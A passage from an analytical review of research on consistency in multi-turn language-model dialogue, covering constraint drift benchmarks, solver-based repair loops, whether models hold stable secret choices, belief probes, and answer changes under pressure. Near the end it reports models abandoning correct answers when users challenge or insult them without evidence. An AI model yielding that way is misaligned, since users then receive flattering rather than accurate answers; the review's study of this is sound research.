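The final schedule puts Bob on Tuesday, which the user ruled out at turn 1. This is a lost commitment, an answer that breaks a consistent set of recorded constraints. A program that checks only whether the four constraints can be satisfied together would miss the error, because the order Dev, Ana, Bob, Chen satisfies them all.

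A contradiction would arise only if the record itself contained an error. For example, if the record listed Chen on Monday instead of Thursday, no schedule could satisfy it, because Dev already has Monday.

The same error can count as either kind, depending on what goes into the record. Salla and colleagues add every answer to the belief state, so under their formula, turn 4 would be a contradiction between "Bob is not on Tuesday" and "Bob is on Tuesday". The distinction still matters for repair, because a lost commitment calls for a new schedule, while a contradictory record needs correcting before any schedule can work.

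### DRIFT-Bench and its repair loop

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, measured the two failures separately. The benchmark, DRIFT-Bench, has 816 test problems, each four to ten turns long. The problems involve scheduling events, seating people at a table, or solving logic grids that assign each of four people a colour, a pet and a profession. The user adds one to three constraints per turn, and an answer is right if it satisfies all the constraints so far.

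Kawada's repair method, MUS-Repair, handles each turn as follows:

1. The model reads the new message and a record of the earlier constraints, and writes a complete answer.
2. An extraction prompt turns the new constraints into formal statements, which the program adds to the record.
3. Z3, a widely used logic solver, checks whether the record is satisfiable and whether the answer obeys it. The program also checks that the answer is readable and complete.
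4. If everything passes, the answer stands. Otherwise the model gets a message about the type of problem and tries again, at most twice.
5. If the record is unsatisfiable, the message also contains a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which gives the method its name.

A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but removing any one makes the rest satisfiable. If the record wrongly had Chen on Monday, "Dev on Monday" and "Chen on Monday" would form such a subset, since there is only one talk a day. "Ana before Chen" and "Chen on Monday" would form another, since nobody can speak before Monday. The constraint on Bob belongs to neither, so the model would not have to reconsider it.

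Kawada compared this method with three others: answering directly, answering after writing up to three short points of reasoning, and answering with the record in view but no checks. The table gives per-turn accuracy.

| Model | Best other method | MUS-Repair | Gain in points | Turns still wrong, of 5,672 | Share of these that are lost commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 1.8 | 3,970 | 100.0% |
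| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 6.8 | 3,504 | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 15.0 | 1,775 | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 8.7 | 2,117 | 99.9% |

Kawada concludes that after repair, models rarely contradict themselves but still forget what they have accepted. The data do not fully support either claim, although even the smallest gain from repair is statistically significant.

### Could the record have become contradictory?

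The program that generates DRIFT-Bench accepts a new constraint only if it is compatible with all the earlier ones. The record is supposed to contain exactly those constraints, so it can become contradictory only through an extraction mistake, such as recording "Thursday" as "Monday".

Such mistakes were rare before any repair, and only Qwen3-32B made a noticeable number. The check for an unsatisfiable record flagged 87 of its turns, compared with one for Qwen3-8B, two for gpt-oss-20b and four for gpt-oss-120b. After the retries, 72 of those 87 records were still contradictory, but Kawada counts only 66 wrong answers with a contradictory record. So in at least six turns, the record was wrong even though the model's answer satisfied everything the user had asked for.

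The repair loop also cannot remove an old mistake. A retry replaces only the constraints extracted at the current turn, so a false entry from turn 3 stays in the record until the end of the dialogue. This may be why the retries produced a consistent record in only 15 of the 87 cases.

The near absence of contradictions is therefore mostly due to the benchmark. This result also provides little evidence about whether a model contradicts its own claims, because each new schedule replaces the last one and the model makes no other claims that could conflict with it. In the Lorenz questions, by contrast, every answer remains a claim about the same system.

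Real users make incompatible requests. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, added conflicting requirements to 100 detailed writing instructions, such as asking for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well when asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, with an average F1 score (which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms) of 87.3%. But when asked to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases.

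These were single messages and the models are no longer current, but a minimal unsatisfiable subset could be valuable here. It would identify the two requests that clash, so the assistant could ask the user which one to drop. Kawada's loop would instead prompt the model for a solution that resolves every issue, which is impossible when the user's requirements conflict.

### What did the retries repair?

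Since so few records were contradictory, minimal unsatisfiable subsets can't explain the gains. For gpt-oss-20b, the solver found that the model's answer conflicted with a satisfiable record on 2,402 turns. A third of those, about 800 turns or 14% of the total, ended with a right answer, which is close to the whole 15-point gain. In these cases the model received only a message that its answer conflicted with the record, with no unsatisfiable subset.

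The message didn't identify the broken constraint. In the scheduling example, it would indicate that something was wrong but not that the problem was Bob on Tuesday. Given only this message, Qwen3-8B ended with a right answer on just 4% of the turns where this conflict occurred, and the number of warnings shows that it usually failed all three attempts. Kawada proposes listing the violated constraints in the message, which the solver could easily do, but did not test this.

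The other three methods had only one attempt per turn, so some of the gain may come from having up to three attempts and a checker that can identify a good one. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of attempts.

Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, ran such a comparison on a related problem. In Zhu's programming dialogues, the user asks for several extra helper functions and later withdraws one of the requests. The rate at which Qwen3-8B still wrote the unwanted function rose from 1.1% to 40.3% as the number of requests increased from two to eight. Two stronger models never made this mistake.

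Zhu's program, ReBIND, keeps a record of all requests, marks the withdrawn ones, and gives the model a fresh list of those still in force before it answers. With the same model, checkers and budget, this reduced the error rate by 19 percentage points compared with checking answers and retrying without a record. Adding further repair steps brought no detectable improvement.

The effect of giving a model a list of rules depends on whether the list includes withdrawn ones. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a perfectly accurate list of formatting rules at every turn. When the list contained only active rules, the share of conversations in which the model neither broke an active rule nor applied a withdrawn one rose from 29% to 39%. When the list also named withdrawn rules under a heading telling the model not to follow them, the model applied those rules 38% of the time,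 up from 13% with no list.

In DRIFT-Bench, where users never withdraw anything, showing the model its record without any checks raised accuracy by about two points for two models and lowered it by two or three points for the other two. A record may help mainly when it replaces a confusing history, as in Zhu's dialogues.

### Is a broken constraint a forgotten one?

With MUS-Repair, the earlier constraints are in the prompt at every turn, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them from the conversation. It can still fail by overlooking one, but also by not finding an arrangement that satisfies them all.

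Forgetting isn't the only cause, because models also make errors at the first turn, when the user has only just stated the constraints. Even with repair, Qwen3-8B gets 28% of first turns wrong and gpt-oss-120b gets 7%. Kawada's check also counts these errors as lost commitments, because it compares the answer with the whole record, including the newest entries.

Kawada's three published transcripts contain a mixture of causes:

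- At one table, the user fixes Karen in seat 3 at turn 1, and the model moves her to seat 4 at turn 4. This is a lost commitment in the ordinary sense.
- In a logic grid, Finley's pet has to come before Drew's, and the model gives Finley a bird and Drew a dog. That is correct alphabetically, but not in the order in which the puzzle lists the pets.
- In a scheduling problem, the model breaks an "implicit" default for how long events last.
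- In another seating answer, Kawada's note says that Ruby in seat 5 is next to Frank in seat 1. At a round table with seven seats, there are two seats between them, so either the note or the checker is wrong.

The last example deserves a check of the code, because seating has by far the lowest scores, between 12% and 39% with repair.

### More turns or more constraints?

With repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy falls from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten. Kawada attributes the drop to the growing number of constraints but also describes it as forgetting that gets worse as the conversation goes on. The benchmark can't separate the two explanations because later turns always have more constraints.

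A simple calculation shows how much the constraints alone could explain. By the last turn, problems have between 11 and 13 constraints on average, or about 1.7 per turn, so a model at turn ten has to satisfy about ten times as many as at turn one. If it had the same independent chance of satisfying each one, however late in the dialogue, its accuracy at turn ten would be

$$0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$$

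The observed 40% is slightly lower than predicted. If all lengths are equally common, only about a seventh of the problems have ten turns, so chance could move the result by about nine points either way. For Qwen3-8B, which starts at 72%, the same calculation predicts 4%, and the observed figure is 6%.

These predictions also fit Kawada's observation that larger models have higher curves but not flatter ones. A model that handles each constraint better does better at every turn, but its accuracy still falls as constraints are added. Each turn's score is already all-or-nothing, like joint goal accuracy, since one broken constraint out of 17 makes the whole answer wrong.

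Kawada did not run the obvious control, which is to give a model all 17 constraints in one message. If the model still got only 40% right, the conversation would not have lowered its accuracy.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, varied dialogue length while holding the number of constraints fixed. They gave seven models a single lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, followed by related questions that never repeated it. The models followed the rule and completed the task 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a longer test of six models with harder rules, the rate was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each length had 72 answers, so the drop from turn 30 to turn 50 is a difference of four answers.

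Adding a second rule affected success more than adding nine turns. In a small test with two rules, models succeeded in 26 of 34 cases (76.5%). If they handled each rule correctly 91% of the time and their errors were independent, the expected success rate would be 83%, which is well within the margin of error of the observed rate.

Weaker models can still follow rules less reliably as a dialogue gets longer. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B that Varshney and Yadav tested never had more than three active rules, yet the share of those rules it followed fell from 89% at the first turn to 65% at the eighth. This score counts each rule separately, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the drop. The number of turns may not be the only cause, because users also changed and withdrew rules, and half the dialogues included an unrelated request.

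### Rules that a model can repeat but doesn't follow

Zhu and Yuan also tested whether models had forgotten the rules they broke. For each of the 79 failures in their main test, they made a copy of the conversation and asked the model to restate the rule. It could do so in 70 cases, or 88.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could still restate the rule in 84.4% of theirs.

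Some of those 70 failures may not be broken rules, because an answer also failed if it followed the rule but didn't properly answer the user's question. In others, the model may have known the rule and tried to follow it. At turn 50, models could restate every numerical rule but broke about a fifth of them, and all five failures involved miscounting something in their own answer.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found the same gap with a different benchmark that is also called DriftBench. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with fixed constraints, while the user kept asking for more novelty or another component. When asked to restate the brief, the models were 97.3% accurate. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.4 stretched or broke at least one constraint in 7.9% of these conversations, and Llama-3.3-70B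 did so in 93.4%. These rates depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 did the grading, its own rate was 42.1%.

Kruthof's experiment included a neutral condition in which the user said only "Continue". On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence to the constraints averaged 3.77 for a single answer, 3.66 after six neutral turns and 3.45 after six turns of pressure. The content of the user's requests therefore reduced adherence more than the number of turns did.

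A model that can restate a rule on request may not have recalled it unprompted, because the request is itself a reminder. When Zhu and Yuan showed the model the rule again, 49 of the 79 failures disappeared completely. This suggests that many lost commitments happen because the model doesn't apply the rule at the right moment, even though it can easily retrieve it.

### Looking up earlier turns

*Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to look for relevant earlier turns before it answers. In one example, a customer asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking. The model copies the turns that give the customer's membership level, the price of the service and the branch that offers it, then reasons from those.

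Training has three stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first marks the smallest set of earlier turns needed to answer each question. Pang and colleagues then fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on examples that copy out those turns. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct formatting, for an answer close to the reference, and for recalling the right turns. If $\hat{H}$ is the set of turns the model recalls and $H^*$ is the set it needs, the recall reward is

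$$2.5 \times \frac{|\hat{H} \cap H^*|}{|\hat{H} \cup H^*|} - 1.25$$

Suppose the model needs turns 1, 5 and 6 but recalls 1, 3 and 5. Two turns are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the reward is 0. A perfect match gives a reward of 1.25. Missing a turn and recalling an unnecessary one both reduce the reward, which discourages the model from copying out the whole conversation.

The method improved answers modestly. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was 78.4 on a new set of long dialogues, compared with 75.0 for the best of six other methods. On CoQA, a collection of question-answering dialogues, it scored 84.0 against 83.1. The headline gain of 4.7% is a relative increase on SimpleQA, from 53.6 to 56.1. SimpleQA consists of standalone factual questions, so better recall of earlier turns probably doesn't explain that gain.

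In a more informative comparison, on dialogues, removing the reinforcement learning stage lowered the rate at which the model recalled the right turns from 92.5% to 85.3%, and its accuracy from 78.9% to 74.1%. Pang and colleagues also adapted the method to work on commercial models without training. In dialogues of 24 turns or more, this version raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.

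They then sorted the wrong answers by cause.

| Length of dialogue | Missed a needed turn | Recalled the wrong turn | Recalled too much | Wrong despite correct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 turns | 23.5% | 15.0% | 5.3% | 56.1% |
| 16 turns | 28.2% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 49.5% |
| 24 turns | 31.9% | 18.1% | 5.7% | 44.3% |
| 32 turns | 35.9% | 19.2% | 6.1% | 38.8% |

These are shares of all errors, not error rates, so the share due to missed turns could rise only because the model made fewer errors of other kinds. But if the model made errors despite correct recall equally often at every dialogue length, errors from missed turns would be more than twice as common at 32 turns as at 8, and the total error rate would be about 45% higher.

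Pang and colleagues deliberately chose dialogues that depend on distant turns, so missed turns probably matter less in ordinary conversations. Even in these dialogues, the largest group of errors at every length came after the model had recalled everything it needed, so better recall could not have prevented those errors.

### Forcing answers to obey the rules

A solver can also change a model's answers without asking the model to try again. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) did this in *BeliefBank* with simple facts about animals and plants. Their program stored each yes/no answer with the model's confidence in it, along with rules such as "a bird is not a fish". A MaxSAT solver then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Penalties were larger for changing a confident answer or breaking a strong rule. The repaired answers were more consistent and more accurate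 than the originals.

The method works when most of the connected answers are right. In the first Lorenz example, the model's answers describe the system as chaotic, deterministic, random and sensitive. Changing only "random" to "not random" removes both contradictions and is also correct. But if the answers were chaotic, not deterministic, random and sensitive, the smallest repair would be to change "chaotic" to "not chaotic". That would make the answers consistent, but it would replace a right answer with a wrong one and leave both original errors in place.

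Thomas tested MaxSAT repair on the second version of ChaosBench-Logic. This version has 40,886 questions about 165 systems, with 27 properties and 78 rules. The solver changed as few answers as possible to satisfy every rule. Thomas scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing.

On questions about single facts, repair removed every rule violation. It raised LLaMA 3.1-8B's score from 0.22 to 0.33 and Mistral-7B's from 0.17 to 0.28, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.006. LLaMA and Mistral still scored low, and many of the solver's changes must have been wrong. If "yes" and "no" are about equally common among the right answers, Mistral's gain amounts to five or six more correct answers per hundred. The solver changed 19 answers per hundred, so it would have corrected about 12 and made about seven wrong.

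Repair lowered LLaMA's score on multi-step questions by 0.20 when Thomas used the repaired facts to answer them. Thomas concludes that a solver can fix answers that break the rules but not errors of reasoning.

The fall may have a simpler cause. Many multi-step questions contain the information needed to answer them. For example, one states that a system has a certain property, lists three rules that lead from that property to "bounded", and asks whether the system is bounded. The repaired facts instead come from the model's own unreliable knowledge of the system, so using them can replace a sound deduction with a false belief. A fairer test would have the solver reason from the premises in the question.

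Thomas also reports that models can answer a question correctly and then give the opposite answer when it is rephrased. As evidence, Thomas cites ten models' average scores of 0.32 on single facts and 0.25 on a set of paraphrased questions. The gap is consistent with that claim, but the scores measure accuracy rather than agreement between answers, and the paraphrased set may cover harder facts. Thomas does not report how often an answer flipped.

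If answers do change with the wording, this kind of repair has a problem, because the solver works from one answer per property and a different wording could have given it different answers to repair.

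## Is there a stable belief behind the answers?

A model can describe the Lorenz system correctly at every turn without consulting any stored belief about it. A chat model receives the whole visible conversation each time it replies, so it could work out each answer afresh from that text and what it learned in training. Its correct answers would still be consistent because they describe the same facts. Someone who sees only the answers couldn't distinguish this from a model forming a belief at the first turn and keeping it.

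The difference between holding a stable belief and giving consistent answers shows up when nothing outside the model settles the answer. If you ask a friend to think of an animal and then ask questions about it, their answers depend on the animal they chose. A model could answer the same questions without having chosen one. It could say "yes" to "Is it a mammal?" and "no" to "Is it a pet?", check each new answer against the earlier ones, and finally name a zebra without contradicting itself.

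### What would count as a belief?

On the behavioural view, it may not matter whether a model stores a belief or rebuilds it every time, as long as the result is reliable. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) treats belief as a matter of degree, so a system believes that eagles are birds to the extent that it acts as if this were true. It should give the same answer when someone rewords the question, and it should get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. But the result isn't always reliable. Ward and colleagues, who also define belief by behaviour, found that a model's truthfulness could hold steady during an interaction in some contexts but mirror the earlier text in others.

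Behavioural tests can go beyond direct questions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions whose answers should differ depending on whether the model believes its earlier false claim or is only stating it. *Belief Coherence in Probabilistic Decision Making* (2026) checks whether a model's decisions fit the probabilities it states, and deliberately avoids defining what the model "really" believes.

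If belief is an internal state, something in the network should represent the claim and influence the answers. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, looked for such representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. They required a representation to track the truth, affect behaviour, be logically coherent, and work across subjects. In large models, the probes tracked truth well, and shifting the activity along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. None of these criteria requires a representation to last from one turn to the next, which is what matters in a dialogue.

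Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs inside a network are too fragile and need grounding in behaviour. But a model's reports about itself, which are a convenient kind of behaviour to study, are also unreliable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models choose as if they had structured priorities but can only partly report what drives their choices.

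### A secret that keeps changing

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned the guessing game into an experiment. The researchers gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99, or ten entities such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model which number or entity it had chosen. The main conversation continued without that question, so the model never saw its earlier replies to it.

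The drift rate is the number of times the reported target changes divided by the number of turns. The questions give the model no reason to change its target, so any change is drift. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, also checked the yes/no answers for contradictions.

| Model | Numbers: drift rate | Numbers: dialogues with a contradiction | Entities: drift rate | Entities: dialogues with a contradiction |
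|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

GPT-4o is the clearest case. Its reported target changed at least once in every dialogue, but the judge found no contradictions in its answers, so a consistency score based on the answers alone would have been perfect.

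A model can have a low drift rate and still change its target in every game. Seed-1.6 did this in the entity dialogues, where its drift rate was only 11%. The workshop slides by Luo and colleagues show a five-turn game, in which a single change would give a rate of 20%, so these dialogues must have been longer. One change in about nine turns would give a rate of 11%.

Claude's 100% drift rate on numbers is odd. A model that picked one of the ten numbers at random after every turn would repeat its previous pick a tenth of the time, for a drift rate of about 90%. Claude never repeated its previous pick, so something more systematic was happening, perhaps a quirk of how it responded to the side question.

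The samples are also small. Judging from the percentages and their standard deviations, most models had about 21 number dialogues and 41 entity dialogues. Many of these branched from a shared opening, so one early change could count several times. The direction of the result is still hard to doubt, since at least 94% of dialogues contained a change in every case for which Luo and colleagues give the figure. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

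### How far the choice moves

Drift rate counts a switch between two nearly tied candidates the same as a complete reversal. For some models, Luo and colleagues could also see the probability that the model gave to each of the ten candidates. They measured how much these probabilities moved between turns with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_e P_t(e)\,\ln\frac{P_t(e)}{P_{t-1}(e)}$$

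Here $P_t(e)$ is the probability of candidate $e$ after turn $t$. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is 0. If the model gives 60% to a panda and 40% to a polar bear, and the two probabilities then swap, the reported target changes but the divergence is only 0.08. If the probabilities are 99% and 1% before they swap, the divergence is 4.5.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had a drift rate of 38% in the entity game, but its average divergence was 0.09. Most of its changes were therefore small movements between close candidates, which suggests it had never settled on one. Seed-1.6 changed its number less than half as often as DeepSeek-V3.1, but its average divergence in that game was 0.99, so its beliefs moved much more.

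Low divergence isn't enough to show a stable choice either. A model that always gave every candidate a probability of 10% would have a divergence of 0 without favoring any of them.

Suppose a model has no target and spreads its probability evenly over the candidates that still fit the visible answers. If a new answer rules out half of them, the divergence for that turn is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the answer is unrelated to the model's current top candidate, it rules out that candidate half the time. GPT-4o's averages on numbers, 0.66 for divergence and 43% for drift, are close to these values. The comparison is loose because ten candidates can be halved only about three times, but GPT-4o's results look more like narrowing down a list than remembering a choice.

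### Training the target to stay put

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,009 number-guessing dialogues that contained no contradictions. One training objective, cross-entropy, trained the model to reproduce the recorded replies to the side question. The other penalised any divergence from the probabilities the model gave when first asked that question.

| Training | Drift rate | Dialogues with a change of target | Dialogues with a contradiction |
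|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 32% | 76% | 14% |
| Divergence penalty only | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% | 95% |

The divergence penalty more than halved the drift rate, but the model still contradicted itself in every dialogue. Cross-entropy training barely reduced the drift rate but removed most of the contradictions. So a steadier reply about the target didn't make the other answers more consistent, as it should have if the target had been guiding them. The judge may have been too strict, since it was told to treat unclear logic as a potential inconsistency, but that applies to all four rows.

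Luo and colleagues report, without figures, that targets stop shifting when the context states which one the model selected. The model then only has to read its target from the context, and it may still answer questions about that target inconsistently.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, asked GPT-4o to imagine an object and then compare it with others in up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. It still did so in 158 games when every question named the object, and in 145 when the model was also given the correct rankings of size, weight and so on.

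The lack of a remembered object therefore explains few of these failures. However, a single contradiction counts as a failure, and 250 questions give many chances for one. If the risk were the same at every question, 173 failures would correspond to a 0.8% chance of a first contradiction at each question, and 158 failures to a 0.6% chance. Naming the object may have reduced the risk per question by about a fifth, even though the number of failures fell only slightly.

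### Could a model pass without a private memory?

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a proof that seems to settle this question. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached the pattern "_ a _ e", which fits both "lake" and "cave", and the player guesses K. The model has to fill in the K if the word is "lake" and reject it if the word is "cave". But a model that sees only the visible text has the same probability of each reply whichever word it "chose", so it can't always be right in both cases. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such model can guarantee both secrecy and consistency.

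The proof needs the extra assumption that the secret can vary while the visible text stays the same. A program that always chooses "lake" responds correctly to every guess, and several words still fit the public record until late in the game. It therefore meets the paper's definitions of consistency and secrecy, even though anyone who knew the rule could win at once. The proof does rule out a secret that the model picks at random and records nowhere.

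A model without private memory could pass Luo and colleagues' test because the ten candidates are in its instructions. It could follow a fixed rule, such as taking the fourth, and apply it again at every turn. The experimenters also ran every model without reasoning at temperature 0, so chance can't explain much of the drift. The models drifted because the accumulating questions and answers affected which target they picked.

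A typical chat model could hold a choice in its internal activity without ever stating it in the text. The activity at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so the activity for the opening of a conversation stays the same as the conversation grows. The model can draw on that activity when it produces later words.

The line between a stored belief and a reconstructed one is blurry in a language model. The computer may keep the activity from earlier turns or recalculate it from the text, and the result is the same apart from tiny rounding differences, so the answers alone can't show which it did. It is more useful to ask whether an early choice controls the later answers. An experimenter could test this by altering the activity at the point where the model supposedly chose, then checking whether all its later answers change to fit a different choice.

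Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to "a fundamental architectural deficiency", but their number test can't show that. They gave 17 models a conversation in which the assistant had said it was thinking of a number from 1 to 10. In separate copies of that conversation, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on up to 10, 200 times each. If a model had a number and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1. Seven models never said yes, so their rates added up to 0.

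Only three models had sums within 0.2 of 1, and even that may be luck. One of them, a version of GPT-4o, had a sum of 1.085. When the range was 1 to 3, its sum was 2.18, so it confirmed more than two of the three numbers on average. When the range was 1 to 20, its sum was 0.08. A model can also reach exactly 1 without choosing a number, by saying yes to each of the ten numbers a tenth of the time.

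### What hidden reasoning would change

A reasoning model can record a choice, such as "I'll take 42", in text that the user doesn't see, but this helps only if that text is still there at the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues point out that standard chat interfaces discard it between turns, so the model has to choose again. In the number test by Huang and colleagues, the experimenters wrote the assistant's first reply, so even the reasoning models had no chance to write down a choice.

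This may also be why reasoning had no clear effect on drift in the guessing game. On numbers, reasoning raised the drift rate for Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and lowered it for Claude. On entities, it lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, raised it for Claude and hardly changed it for Seed-1.6. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overthink simple tasks, but they don't state whether the models could see their earlier reasoning. They also couldn't set the temperature to 0 for some reasoning models, including Claude, so some of the changes may be due to random sampling.

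If the interface keeps the reasoning, the choice stays in the context, where the model can read it but the user can't. Baldelli and colleagues treat this as the upper limit of what a memory can achieve, although the context keeps growing. Their alternative, which needs less context, is a private note that the model updates each turn.

Researchers tested whether a model keeps to one secret by splitting the conversation at some point. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked about a different candidate that fit what had been said so far. The model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. The tasks were Hangman and a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, and so did systems that look up stored text. Adding a private working memory restored consistency.

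The models in that test could keep a choice once they had somewhere to write it. A private note stores a commitment in a form an experimenter can read, unlike a belief spread across a network's internal activity.

### Questions with no wrong option

Most tests of consistency use questions with a right answer rather than secret choices, so their results mix knowledge with stability. If two models answer a question before and after a long passage of text, the one that knows the answer will probably give it both times, while the one that is guessing may not. The first will look more stable, even though the models may differ only in what they know.

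*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, and compares a model's belief before and after the context grows. Since no option is wrong, a later change of answer can't be the correction of a mistake. The design also separates changes of belief from reasoning failures and biases. Without this separation, a model with a fixed habit, such as always choosing the first option, would seem perfectly stable.

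Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved belief consistency, but the same models made more logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues infer that belief consistency and surface consistency are not necessarily linked. The fine-tuning results for Qwen also suggest this, since training made what it targeted more stable but did not remove the model's contradictions.

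A model's own answers can also shift its belief. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. A model's own answers give it no new evidence about the question, so its probabilities shouldn't move in a predictable direction on average, a condition called the martingale property. The models violated this condition early in the sequence, when their beliefs drifted, and then settled down. A belief that is stable at the end of such a sequence may therefore be a product of the repeated answers rather than one the model held at the start.

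### Being right and fitting in

Probing the network's internals doesn't remove the problem, because a probe may detect agreement with the conversation instead of truth. In most conversations the two coincide, since an answer that fits a correct history is usually correct.

Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, trained probes to recognise correct steps in tasks where Qwen-2.5-7B uses software tools over several steps. Some probes used the network's hidden states, its internal activity at each word. Others used statistics on attention, which governs how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. All the probes were trained on examples with no mistakes in the preceding steps.

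The researchers then built a test from histories that did contain a mistake. It contrasted wrong steps that followed smoothly from the mistake with correct steps that contradicted the history and repaired the mistake. For example, calling the Lorenz system deterministic after wrongly calling it random would be a repair.

Each probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the general comparison, the simplest hidden-state probe scored 0.90 on one collection of tasks and 0.77 on another. On the special test, all three hidden-state probes scored at or below 0.5, so they tended to rank the wrong step that fitted the history above the correct one. The attention probe scored well above 0.5.

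Kim and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode agreement with the earlier text, which they call belief-consistency, and not correctness. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the hidden-state probes apparently learned to detect agreement. Agreement and correctness nearly always coincided in the training examples, so a probe could succeed by learning either one. The hidden states might still contain information about correctness that a probe trained on flawed histories could find.

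The distinction matters in practice because developers can use probes as a reward when they train a model. A probe that gives higher scores to agreement would penalise corrections, as a score that measures only consistency does. On the first collection of tasks, training with a hidden-state probe as the reward led to a 14% success rate, compared with 19% when rewarding only the final result. That fits the explanation, but each figure averages three runs that varied by about six points. On the second collection, the two rewards did about equally well, at 38% and 39%. PAIR, which uses attention to correct the hidden-state score, reached 25% on the first collection and 45% on the second.

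A probe that scores well on ordinary dialogues may have detected only the model's tendency to agree with the preceding text. Placing the tested statement after a conversation that got it wrong would be a harder test of Mendozza and Søgaard's truth-tracking probes.

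## When should a model change its answer, and do models do so at the right times?

Suppose a user simulating the Lorenz equations tells a model that the parameter $\rho$ is 28 and asks whether the simulation is chaotic. The right answer is yes. Whether the model should change that answer depends on what happens next.

| What happens | Right final answer | Model that never changes its answer | Model that always changes its answer |
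|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers yes, and the user asks "Are you sure?" | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| The model answers yes, the conversation turns to other subjects for an hour, and the user asks again | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| The model answers yes, and the user reports having misread the setting, which is 10 | No | Wrong | Right |
| The model mistakenly answers no, and the user asks "Are you sure?" | Yes | Wrong | Right |

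Both models are right half the time. A score that counts unchanged answers gives the stubborn model 100% but an ideal model only 50%, because the ideal model changes its answer in the last two cases.

A fixed answer key with "yes" in every row doesn't solve the problem. At $\rho = 10$ the equations settle into a steady state, so the ideal model answers "no" in the third case and is marked wrong under this key. The ideal model and the stubborn one then both score 75%.

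The first two rows show different ways a model can go wrong. It can give in to pressure that carries no evidence, or its answer can shift as the conversation gets longer, even though nobody has challenged it. Both are drift, but they need different tests. In the third row, the change is a justified revision because the model has received new evidence.

### Pressure without evidence

In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models stick to correct answers, using 700 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, science and common sense. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it eight times without giving any evidence. Some challenges were mild, such as "Are you sure?" In others, they insulted the model, claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed, or suggested a particular wrong answer.

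In one experiment, each dialogue repeated a single challenge eight times, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. In the other, each dialogue used all eight challenges in random order, and some models' accuracy dropped sharply.

To score these dialogues, Li and colleagues introduced position-weighted consistency (PWC):

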